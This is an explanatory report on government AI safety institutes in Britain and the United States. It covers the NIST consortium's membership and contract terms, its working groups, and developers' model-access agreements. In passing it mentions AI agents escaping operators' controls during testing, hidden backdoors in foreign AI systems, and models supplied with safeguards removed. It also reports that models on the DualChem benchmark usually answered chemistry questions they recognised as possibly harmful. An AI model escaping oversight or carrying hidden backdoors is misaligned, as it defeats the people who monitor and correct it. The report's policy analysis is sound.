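# Industry membership in government AI safety consortia and the research priorities of AI safety institutes

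## What are AI safety institutes, and what would it mean for industry to set their priorities?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, researches the risks they pose and shares its findings with ministers, other governments and industry. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in early 2024, and Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave.

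The institutes work closely with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Developers let the institutes test their models, join government research consortia and once employed some of the institutes' senior staff. Kore and Dhawan report a dispute over the consequences. Some critics argue that governments may use the institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation, while supporters regard them as the technical groundwork that good regulation needs. The underlying question is who decides what the institutes study. If developers do, even indirectly, public research may drift toward work they are comfortable with, such as testing models, and away from work they would prefer not to see done, such as research on how to limit what they may build.

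### Why governments created them

In May 2023, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree that a new government task force could test their latest models before release, a deal no other government had.

At the time the companies did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government objected that developers' own safety research followed no common standard. It also said that some tests need secret knowledge about weapons, which only a state can supply, and that ministers could not write effective rules for a technology they did not understand. This last argument presents testing as preparation for regulation. The institute's mission was "to minimise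 surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

The same paper gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments, universities and the public. Kore and Dhawan use the same list to define safety institutes in general. Developers were involved from the start, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists Google DeepMind, alongside the United States and Singapore, among the new institute's partners.

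The American institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

### The names

The UK institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

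The US institute started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announcing the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

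NIST also runs a separate membership body, the US consortium. NIST announced it as the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, launched it on 8 February 2024 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. By October 2026, ExecutiveGov was calling it the NIST SI Consortium.

### How an institute differs from a regulator and from a consortium

Unlike a regulator, neither the UK nor the US institute can fine a company or keep its product off the market. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In 2025 the US Commerce Department based the renamed US institute on "voluntary agreements" with developers and called it industry's primary point of contact in government.

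The Associated Press compared AI safety testing with car crash testing in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The American road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute can test AI models, but somebody else has to set the standards. Nobody in Britain had done so when TIME looked in January 2025, although the Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI companies before it won the 2024 election. The European Union put its AI safety unit inside the office that enforces its AI Act, so the same office handles both testing and enforcement.

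A consortium, by contrast, is an association of outside organisations that do joint research with a public body, each under its own contract. Members of the US consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, only organisations can join, not individuals. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in the first round, and by May 2026 it put the number of organisations at more than 280. Its member list includes Amazon, Anthropic and Apple alongside universities, a medical school, Boeing, the campaign group Black in AI and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. Frontier developers are a small minority of the names, but a head count is a poor measure of influence when a few members own the models that everyone else wants to study.

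### Evaluation and structural constraint

Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask. The US institute developed it with Scale AI, a company that sells testing and evaluation services. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

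An evaluation result may alarm a minister or prompt a company to fix its safeguards, but it does not oblige anyone to act. The UK government's definition of evaluation rules out a pass or fail mark.

A structural constraint is a rule that limits what companies may build or release, or which companies may do so. For example, a law could require a government licence to train a model using more than a fixed amount of computing power. That law would bind developers before any test took place and regardless of the results. Binding pauses and legal liability for harm are also structural constraints.

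Testing and limits can work together. In early 2025 the UK institute was drawing up capability thresholds, test results that would signal severe risk and could trigger tougher regulation. Testing competes with limits only if the results never lead to a rule, or if testing takes money and attention needed for work on limits.

Governments gave the institutes no power to impose limits, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing so. They can still study limits, for instance by working out how an inspector would check that a company had kept to a computing cap. In 2023 the UK government listed a similar project, developing methods for verifying compliance with AI regulation, among those its institute might take on. A fairer criticism, if one is warranted, would be that the institutes neglect such work.

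How much that neglect would matter depends on how reliable the tests are. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". A test that can reveal a danger may still be unable to show that none exists. That limit is a reason to want rules that apply without waiting for a test result, though a weaker one for people who expect the science to improve quickly.

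### How a company can affect a public research agenda

Joining a consortium puts a company's staff in the working groups where NIST discusses its drafts. In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. Members of a consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the text before publication. Such comments can change a document's details, but they come after its subject has been chosen.

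Access agreements, under which a developer lets an institute test its models, limit what the institute can investigate, even if the company never mentions research priorities. In 2023 British officials asked developers for their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request because they had concluded that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned and thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies. Irving later said that, with the institute's level of access, some experiments could only be done inside the companies, and that he would ask for weights again if the work required them. Institutes can also influence companies through these agreements. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after the two institutes found problems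 in their systems.

People bring ideas with them when they change jobs. The UK AI Security Institute lists Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The 2023 plan also foresaw secondments, temporary postings from which employees return to their company, which gives them more reason than former employees to worry about what the company thinks.

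Companies can affect an institute's funding by contributing to a research programme, providing free computing time or lobbying over its public budget. The UK institute receives £66 million a year from the state, while the American one receives $10 million, about an eighth as much. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. This request is equally consistent with a sincere wish for competent government testers and with a preference for testers over licensing officials.

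Formal comments are the most open route because anyone can submit them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the help an AI system gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Companies that run such tests every week have more to contribute than most, and more staff to write comments. Comments can influence the research agenda more directly when the government asks what it should study next, since comments on a finished draft mainly affect method.

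A company can help build a test without choosing its subject, so taking part does not amount to setting priorities. Scale AI helped build DualChem, but its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had picked chemistry as the subject. That is the company's own account, and a firm selling tests to governments has an interest in seeming to leave the choice to them.

### Four explanations for a matching agenda

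An institute's agenda may closely resemble a developer's view of the problem, with a focus on finding dangerous capabilities, measuring them and strengthening safeguards. Mirroring is a neutral term for this resemblance, whatever its cause. Calling it regulatory capture accuses a public body of having come to serve the industry it oversees. That term fits the institutes only loosely because they have no legal authority over developers, and mirroring has at least three other possible causes.

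If developers' influence produced the match, we would expect to find institutes making changes in developers' favour after developers requested them. This would be most telling where universities or campaign groups had asked for something else, because a granted request proves little if everybody made it. It would be stronger evidence if an institute had announced work and then dropped it after a developer objected. Institutes that rely on voluntary access should also match developers more closely than those that can demand access by law. In the dispute over weights, developers refused and officials gave way, but that dispute concerned how to test models and did not affect which risks to test for.

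The same researchers may instead have shaped both agendas by bringing their ideas from company to government. In that case, the ideas should appear in papers that the institutes' staff wrote before they joined, and the institutes' agenda should shift when the research leaders change. The agenda should also include topics that interest these researchers but do nothing for a company's profits, because researchers keep their interests when they leave a company but no longer share its commercial position. Biographies alone cannot settle the matter, since one would expect to find former OpenAI employees at the institutes under either explanation.

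Institutes and companies may have similar priorities because anyone facing the problem would choose the same work. A government that has to deal with a technology it does not understand will probably begin by measuring it, as the British government argued in 2023. If people with no ties to developers, such as independent academics and institutes in countries without a frontier company, also start with evaluation, developers' preferences explain little. But the UK government also promised that its institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not do or were not doing. Heavy overlap with companies' in-house research would therefore count against this explanation, unless the overlap consisted of checking the companies' claims.

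Ministers may have chosen the agenda for their own reasons. If so, it should change after elections and appointments, and some of the changes should be of no commercial use to American or British developers. Lutnick's 2025 instructions included looking for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems, which is an ordinary concern of a security service. Politicians can also steer the institutes' work. In autumn 2026 the White House asked officials at the US institute to report to it informally, according to former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

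Ministerial choice is the hardest of the four to separate from industry influence, because a developer can persuade a minister to instruct the institute, and the institute's own files will contain only the instruction. Lutnick also told the US institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Most American developers would welcome that instruction, but its wording doesn't show whether any of them asked for it.

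## What did joining the US consortium give developers?

For $1,000 a year, a member of the US consortium could have its staff work with government scientists in the groups that prepared NIST's guidance on testing AI. NIST kept the final decision on what those groups did. On paper, OpenAI got no more from membership than Beck's Superior Hybrids did. Developers may have got more in practice, but NIST has published little about what happened in the meetings.

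### How NIST recruited members

NIST announced the consortium in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, data, products or models. Applicants had to write a letter of interest describing their intended role, their expertise and the products or data they would use. NIST would choose among the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

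NIST hoped members would contribute anything from knowledge of red-teaming, psychometrics or economics to rooms for workshops. Most applicants could offer an expert, but very few had a frontier model or computing infrastructure on the scale of a large cloud company. NIST did not promise to use the products members proposed.

Applicants had 75 days, until 15 January 2024. NIST had admitted more than 200 of the 600-odd applicants by the time Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium that February, and it later admitted more from the same pool. Membership had passed 290 by December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. In May 2026 NIST gave the figure as "more than 280", so the consortium seems to have stopped growing well before NIST reopened it to newcomers.

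A first-come rule leaves little room for favouritism if officials follow it. But NIST also planned to start work only once it had letters covering "all the necessary components and capabilities", which suggests that officials considered what applicants offered as well as when they applied. NIST undertook in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) to tell applicants whether it had selected or declined them. The published list includes only successful applicants, so outsiders can't check whether NIST declined some kinds of organisation more often than others.

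Officials said openly that they wanted companies involved. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said in the call for participants that the agency was "responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products. Raimondo told reporters at the launch that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry", according to PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety*. On this view, the guidance is for companies, so it would be odd to write it without them. This is a good argument for voluntary guidance, but it would be much weaker for binding rules, because companies would be helping to write their own obligations.

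### Who joined

The list NIST published at the launch has 225 entries, but the non-profit Humane Intelligence appears twice, which leaves 224 members. They fall roughly into the following groups.

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 113 | Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte, Pfizer |
| Trade associations and industry consortia | 14 | Frontier Model Forum, BSA, Bank Policy Institute |
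| Universities and colleges | 38 | Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Wichita State |
| Civil society and other non-profits | 52 | METR, RAND, UnidosUS, IEEE, Cleveland Clinic |
| Public bodies | 3 | California's technology department, Kansas's IT office, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services |

Some of these placements are debatable. The non-profit row includes hospitals, professional societies and research institutes as well as campaign groups, and only about fifteen of its 52 members are mainly advocacy or civil-rights organisations. The universities of Oklahoma and Buffalo each have two research centres that are counted separately. NIST also marked five members as provisional, among them Stability AI, Thomson Reuters and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Reclassifying the doubtful cases would change each row by only a handful and would not alter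 the overall picture, in which companies and their associations made up 131 of the 224 members, or nearly three-fifths.

xAI is missing from the list, so only four of the five best-known frontier developers joined at the start. A looser definition would add Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and Inflection AI, which also trained large general-purpose models, and would bring the total to eight. Some of them had more than one way in. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, in 2023, and it became a founding member of the consortium in its own right. Microsoft also owned GitHub, another member.

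The 131 were not a single bloc, though. In the members' statements that NIST published at the launch, several companies described an interest in a particular part of the work. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarks, welcomed the attention to protecting content and noted that robust watermarks were already available. Adobe looked forward to guidance on authenticating digital content and mentioned the open standard it was promoting for that purpose. BABL AI audits AI systems, and Citadel AI makes software for testing them. Whatever OpenAI or Google thinks, companies like these gain if everyone has to test, so the consortium's emphasis on evaluation may reflect their interests as well as the developers'.

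The large developers' statements were blander. Kent Walker of Google wrote that members working together could "align responsible AI practices globally", and David Zapolsky of Amazon hoped to help inform international standards for the benefit of its customers. Press statements deserve little weight, but both men were thinking about other countries. A company that sells in many countries would rather meet one widely copied guideline than a different rule in each market.

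Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, wanted the consortium to take a "sociotechnical" approach from the earliest stages, examining how people and institutions use a system as well as how the system performs. Imbue, a start-up building AI agents, wanted standards for agents in place before anyone built the most capable ones.

### What the contract gave a member

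NIST posted an evaluation copy of the members' CRADA, a template dated December 2023, so the terms are public even though the signed copies are not. Many of the terms use standard wording. They can be compared with the contract NIST later wrote for a dietary supplements consortium, where AI companies' influence is not a concern.

Members paid $1,000 a year. If all 224 organisations on the launch list had paid, NIST would have collected $224,000 a year, when its annual budget was just over $1.6 billion, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. The fee was too small to buy a developer influence, and NIST would hardly notice if one stopped paying. Staff time was the larger burden. In its contract for the dietary supplement consortium, which is covered by the same federal statute on cooperative research, NIST states that it cannot pay members, though they may contribute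 money. A company with a policy department can send someone to every meeting of every group, while a small civil-rights organisation has to drop other work to take part.

In addition to the working groups, NIST could form steering committees and appoint members to them. Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 left final authority with NIST, so members could advise, draft and object, but could not outvote the agency. Companies therefore did not control decisions, even though they made up most of the membership.

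The dietary supplement contract has the same rule on final authority, but its steering committee includes at least one representative of every member, usually for a one-year term. NIST used the same seating arrangement in another consortium contract. For the AI consortium, it gave itself a choice over seats. That is probably justified, since a committee with more than 200 seats would have been too large to be useful, but it made steering seats scarce and left officials to decide who got them.

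Clause 4.5 provides for a 30-day review of drafts for proprietary information before publication. NIST's dietary supplement contract defines proprietary information as scientific, business or financial information, possibly including trade secrets, that was developed entirely at private expense and is not already public. A developer could therefore use the review to keep the details of an unreleased safety filter out of a report. Under that definition, it could not have material removed just because the material was embarrassing or the developer disagreed with the conclusions.

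Clause 4.6 keeps national-security testing of specific models out of the consortium. The institute negotiated separate access agreements for that work with individual developers. This clause was probably the most important one for frontier developers, because it let them join without exposing their models to examination by 200 other organisations, several of them competitors. It also excluded the consortium's other members from the most sensitive testing the US institute did, so a campaign group could not expect membership to show it how a new model performed on weapons questions.

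Clause 5.1 puts the consortium's results in the public domain. No member could own a testing method the group produced or charge rivals for it. Developers that stayed out, such as xAI, could use the published results for free, so the advantage of membership was seeing the work early and commenting on it.

Clause 6.1 requires NIST to offer every member the same contract amendments. This protects small members from side deals between NIST and large ones; for example, Google could not accept the research plan on special terms. The clause also lets NIST change the terms for all members at once, as it did in 2025 and again for the 2026 relaunch, when existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in. Under the dietary supplement contract, NIST may expel a member that does not sign in time.

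Together, these terms suggest that NIST wanted companies' knowledge and was careful not to give them control in return. But NIST offers similar terms to makers of vitamin pills, so the terms are weak evidence that it was worried about AI developers in particular.

### The five working groups

NIST set up five groups after a public workshop on 17 November 2023, according to Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a law firm's summary:

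1. risk management for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content;
2. synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and ways to label or detect them;
3. capability evaluations;
4. red-teaming;
5. safety and security.

These correspond closely to the tasks the government gave the consortium at its launch. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* lists guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking, all under President Biden's executive order. It describes the membership as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established.

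The November 2023 notice had given the consortium a wider set of nine tasks, including guidance on the skills AI workers need and research into how people make sense of AI in different settings. Neither of these two got its own group, though members may have worked on them within one of the five. Data & Society's sociotechnical approach would have fitted the research task most naturally. None of the nine tasks concerned structural constraints, so a member who wanted to study how a licensing scheme might work would have had no obvious group to join.

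NIST had published that list before any company signed a contract, so consortium membership cannot explain its contents. Developers may have influenced it in other ways.

### Could a developer have a topic dropped?

Suppose a frontier developer in the consortium wants the capability-evaluation group to stop working on ways to measure whether a model helps people make chemical weapons. The company might think that a published method would become the basis for a rule, or that its next model would score badly.

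A company can argue in the working group that the science is too immature, or that publishing test questions would help a poisoner. The second argument is serious. Other members can respond, and the launch list includes several with the knowledge to do so, such as SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risk. But outsiders don't know which members sat in which group, so they can't tell whether the company faced any well-informed opposition.

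If NIST has given the company a steering seat, the company can make the same case there. Otherwise it can ask for a seat, which NIST can refuse. Either way, the clauses on final authority leave the decision to NIST, whose officials can keep the topic even if every developer involved objects.

If the group keeps the topic and produces a draft, the company gets a 30-day review, during which it can ask for the removal of a passage that reveals its confidential test data. It cannot use the review to remove the topic itself, so the most it can gain is a cut in the text and perhaps some delay. Asking for a contract amendment would not help either, because NIST would have to agree to it and then offer it to every other member.

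A company can still refuse to cooperate. It can stop sending staff, sharing data or lending models, or it can leave the consortium. The effect depends on the research. Anyone can question a model that is already on sale, but only the company can supply a version with the safeguards switched off for comparison. If a developer withdraws from a project that needs such a version, the project may end, because NIST's final authority lets it decide what to study but doesn't give it the model.

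The company can also lobby the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, but so could a company that had never joined the consortium.

The easiest way for a company to influence the consortium's work is also the one that leaves the least trace. A NIST official might hear the company's argument against pursuing a topic in the first meeting, find it persuasive, and move the group on to something else. This would break no rules, and the official might be right. Outsiders would see only that no report on the topic appeared, which could also happen because the group ran out of time.

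Work on chemical and biological misuse survived. Members presented it at the consortium's first full meeting in December 2024, and NIST said in May 2026 that it was restarting the group responsible. The group had apparently paused, but the whole consortium had gone quiet, and NIST expected its activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026. There is no sign here that developers blocked the work, though they may not have found the topic uncomfortable in the first place.

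### What happened in the meetings

The contract shows who could make decisions, but not who attended, who wrote the first drafts or whom NIST chose for its steering committees. Those facts matter more for judging influence. People who write the first draft of a guideline, for example, settle most of its content before anyone else comments.

NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Its results are public, in keeping with clause 5.1. Its proceedings are much harder to follow. NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting, held at the University of Maryland, describes three pieces of work that members presented:

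- a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI, based on NIST's existing guidance;
- an analysis of how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse, covering what models can do, which threats to plan for and how to run the tests;
- an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

All three outputs are useful to developers to some degree, because they help a company test, protect or report on a model it already plans to release. They would also be useful to a regulator, which could, for example, make a reporting template that is voluntary today compulsory. We therefore cannot tell from the outputs alone whose preferences produced them.

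The rest of NIST's account names no presenter or committee member. Its headline mentions research priorities for 2025, but the text does not list them. The only person quoted is NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, who praised members for "selflessly" working together.

A few members have written about taking part. BABL AI, an auditing firm, described the same meeting as a members-only event, held in person and online, at which participants "helped set priorities" for the following year. If that is accurate, members had some say in the agenda as well as the wording of drafts, although the firm had a reason to present its role as important. BABL AI dates the meeting to 3 December, while NIST gives 7 December, a Saturday. The record is too thin to settle the date or who said what.

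LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella body for open-source AI projects, reported that members of its community had joined all five working groups. So an organisation with enough volunteers could take part in every group, and presumably a company with enough employees could too. Ohio State University's *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security* describes the consortium as a source of guidance for the institute, which is a stronger role than the contract gives it. This may only be because universities like to announce that they advise the government.

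None of these accounts mentions a frontier developer pushing for or against a topic, but this is only weak evidence that none did. Members who expect to keep working with NIST and each other have little reason to publish complaints, and membership announcements are unlikely to contain them. Meeting minutes or the names of steering committee members would be far more informative, but NIST's pages about the consortium include neither.

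### What members may say in public

Since the relaunch, members have had less freedom to describe the consortium publicly. Clause 7.5 of the 2023 template pre-approved a description that members could use. Under the amended contract, they may use only the approved description. NIST published the permitted text in guidance updated on 30 July 2026. It covers the purpose of the collaboration and states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through it. According to the guidance, members should make no further public statements about the consortium, and NIST will take "appropriate action" if they do.

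Members may share news about NIST's AI work on social media only after NIST has published it. A member planning an outside article, such as a newspaper opinion piece, has to send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will "review and clear" it with NIST's press office. The guidance does not specify whether this rule applies to any article about AI or only to those about the consortium. The narrower reading is more sensible, but a cautious university lawyer would probably assume the wider one.

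An ordinary reason for strictness is that the consortium had hundreds of members, many of them selling AI products or AI audits, and some were bound to advertise their membership as a government endorsement. The sentence on endorsement is clearly there to stop them, but a ban on claims of endorsement would have done that without restricting anything else a member might want to say.

The wider ban affects members unevenly. A frontier developer loses little because it can talk to officials directly. A civil-rights group or an academic who believed that companies were steering a working group would have only publicity to fall back on, and would now have to clear the complaint with the agency it was about or leave the consortium. Members can still object inside the groups, and the guidance does not cover testimony to Congress. But NIST would now have to clear accounts like BABL AI's before publication,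 and the public will probably learn less from members about the renamed consortium than it did about the original.

NIST itself should have a full list of each developer's participants. Under the same 2026 guidance, a member's contract must name everyone who contributes on its behalf, even informally or briefly, and new people cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. The list would not show who spoke or drafted, but it would show how many people OpenAI or Google sent compared with other members, and a congressional committee could ask for it.

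## What do developers and institutes agree when models are shared?

Consortium membership gave NIST no right to test a member's models. To get access for testing, the US and UK institutes make separate agreements with individual companies. Most are memoranda of understanding (MoUs), written statements of shared intent that usually have no legal force. The companies with access agreements are not all the same as those in the consortium. xAI was not on the consortium's launch list but agreed in May 2026 to give the US institute early access to its models. Meta joined the consortium at the start but was not among the companies whose access agreements NIST announced or renegotiated that month.

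Only some of the agreements are public. The UK government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they contain little about testing. The American agreements are mainly about testing, but the NIST press releases announcing them summarise the terms without giving the full text.

### The Bletchley promise

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the UK government early or priority access to their models. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of developers and governments backed testing new models before and after release. The plan was voluntary and did not settle how much access a company should give or how early.

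Companies were slow to give the institutes early access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the UK institute anything close to pre-release access. OpenAI and Meta had given none, and Anthropic was still discussing how such tests might work. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) supports this, reporting that Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with the institute since November 2023. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

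Developers had commercial reasons to hesitate over sharing models. Testing can delay a launch while competitors go ahead, and an unreleased model is one of a company's most valuable secrets.

British ministers have since described a better record. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another exchange on Westminster Brief, a minister claimed that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged" could mean anything from full testing to a conversation, so the June statement, which names two models, is better evidence.

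Testing before release was also the part of the British plan that survived. In a January 2026 speech, a speaker in the Lords praised the institute as a safety check that did not stunt innovation, but complained that the government had stalled on binding rules for the most powerful models (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

### The American agreements of 2024

NIST announced its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum set up a framework for the US institute to get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The announcement does not define "major", so a company that releases several models a year could reasonably disagree with officials about which ones qualify.

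The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. After a test, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the company, which would decide how to respond. NIST mentioned no duty to delay a release, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

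Both companies welcomed the arrangement. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would give the rest of the world a framework to build on. Waters, who quotes both men in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, notes that California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI. A developer worried about that bill had a motive to show that voluntary testing worked. But the timing is weak evidence of that motive, because both companies had agreed to government testing in Britain more than a year earlier.

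### What changed in 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, President Trump's strategy of July 2025. Under that plan, the US institute leads national-security assessments of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes the five companies with agreements as all the major frontier labs, which is correct only if Meta is not counted as one.

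NIST's emphasis had shifted from safety risks and safety improvements in the first announcement, in 2024, to national security, voluntary product improvements and "the state of international AI competition" in the second. NIST attributes the renegotiation to the administration's directives, and nothing in its announcement suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for it. The testing seems to have changed less than the language. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre was still mainly evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

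NIST also disclosed that developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block harmful answers. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a nerve agent, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have helped. With the safeguards off, the evaluator can measure what the model can do and, by comparing the two versions, how much the safeguards achieve. NIST did not explain who decides when a developer should supply such a version.

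The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the US institute convenes. Classified testing probably gives officials more control over the questions, since a developer's staff may not be cleared to see them.

By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how many took place before release or whether any company declined a test.

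Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* said that the work would include testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft and US government scientists will develop shared datasets and workflows for testing the company's models. This is the clearest public statement about who designs the tests under any of the agreements. Microsoft knows its systems better than NIST does and can direct testers to weak spots. But a company that helps design the tests also knows what they cover, and it may steer the work, perhaps unintentionally, toward risks it already knows how to handle.

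Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while it was in dispute with other parts of the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that two lawsuits were unresolved. Anthropic may value government testing enough to keep it separate from the dispute, or it may have felt it could not risk another one in Washington. Either way, "voluntary" only loosely describes an agreement between a government and a company that depends on that government's goodwill.

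### The thirty-day framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a second voluntary scheme, led by the Treasury and the security agencies. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware had noted reports that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a compulsory review of models before release. Such a review could have become a structural constraint. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

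The order sets out the scheme roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
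4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

NIST's parent department has only a consulting role. The thirty-day maximum also favours quick automated tests over longer work, such as a three-month study of what a team of hackers can do with a model's help. This limit can narrow the research even if no developer objects to a topic. NIST's own agreements are less restrictive on time because they also cover testing after release.

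The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document or disclose the testing metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

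The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, partly because they do not depend on developers' money. The proposal mainly addresses the agency's errors, but the secrecy also makes company influence hard to judge, because the order told agencies to design the framework with developers and outsiders cannot see what the developers asked for.

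### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK institute's parent ministry, signed and published three memoranda with frontier developers in 2025. Most of the memoranda's text is about economic growth and public services.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) deals mostly with online government services, start-ups, scientific research and the supply chain for advanced AI. One paragraph commits the parties to continue the research that Anthropic and the institute were already doing on capabilities and security risks. The parties also intend to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models. The memorandum has no term on access to Anthropic's models.

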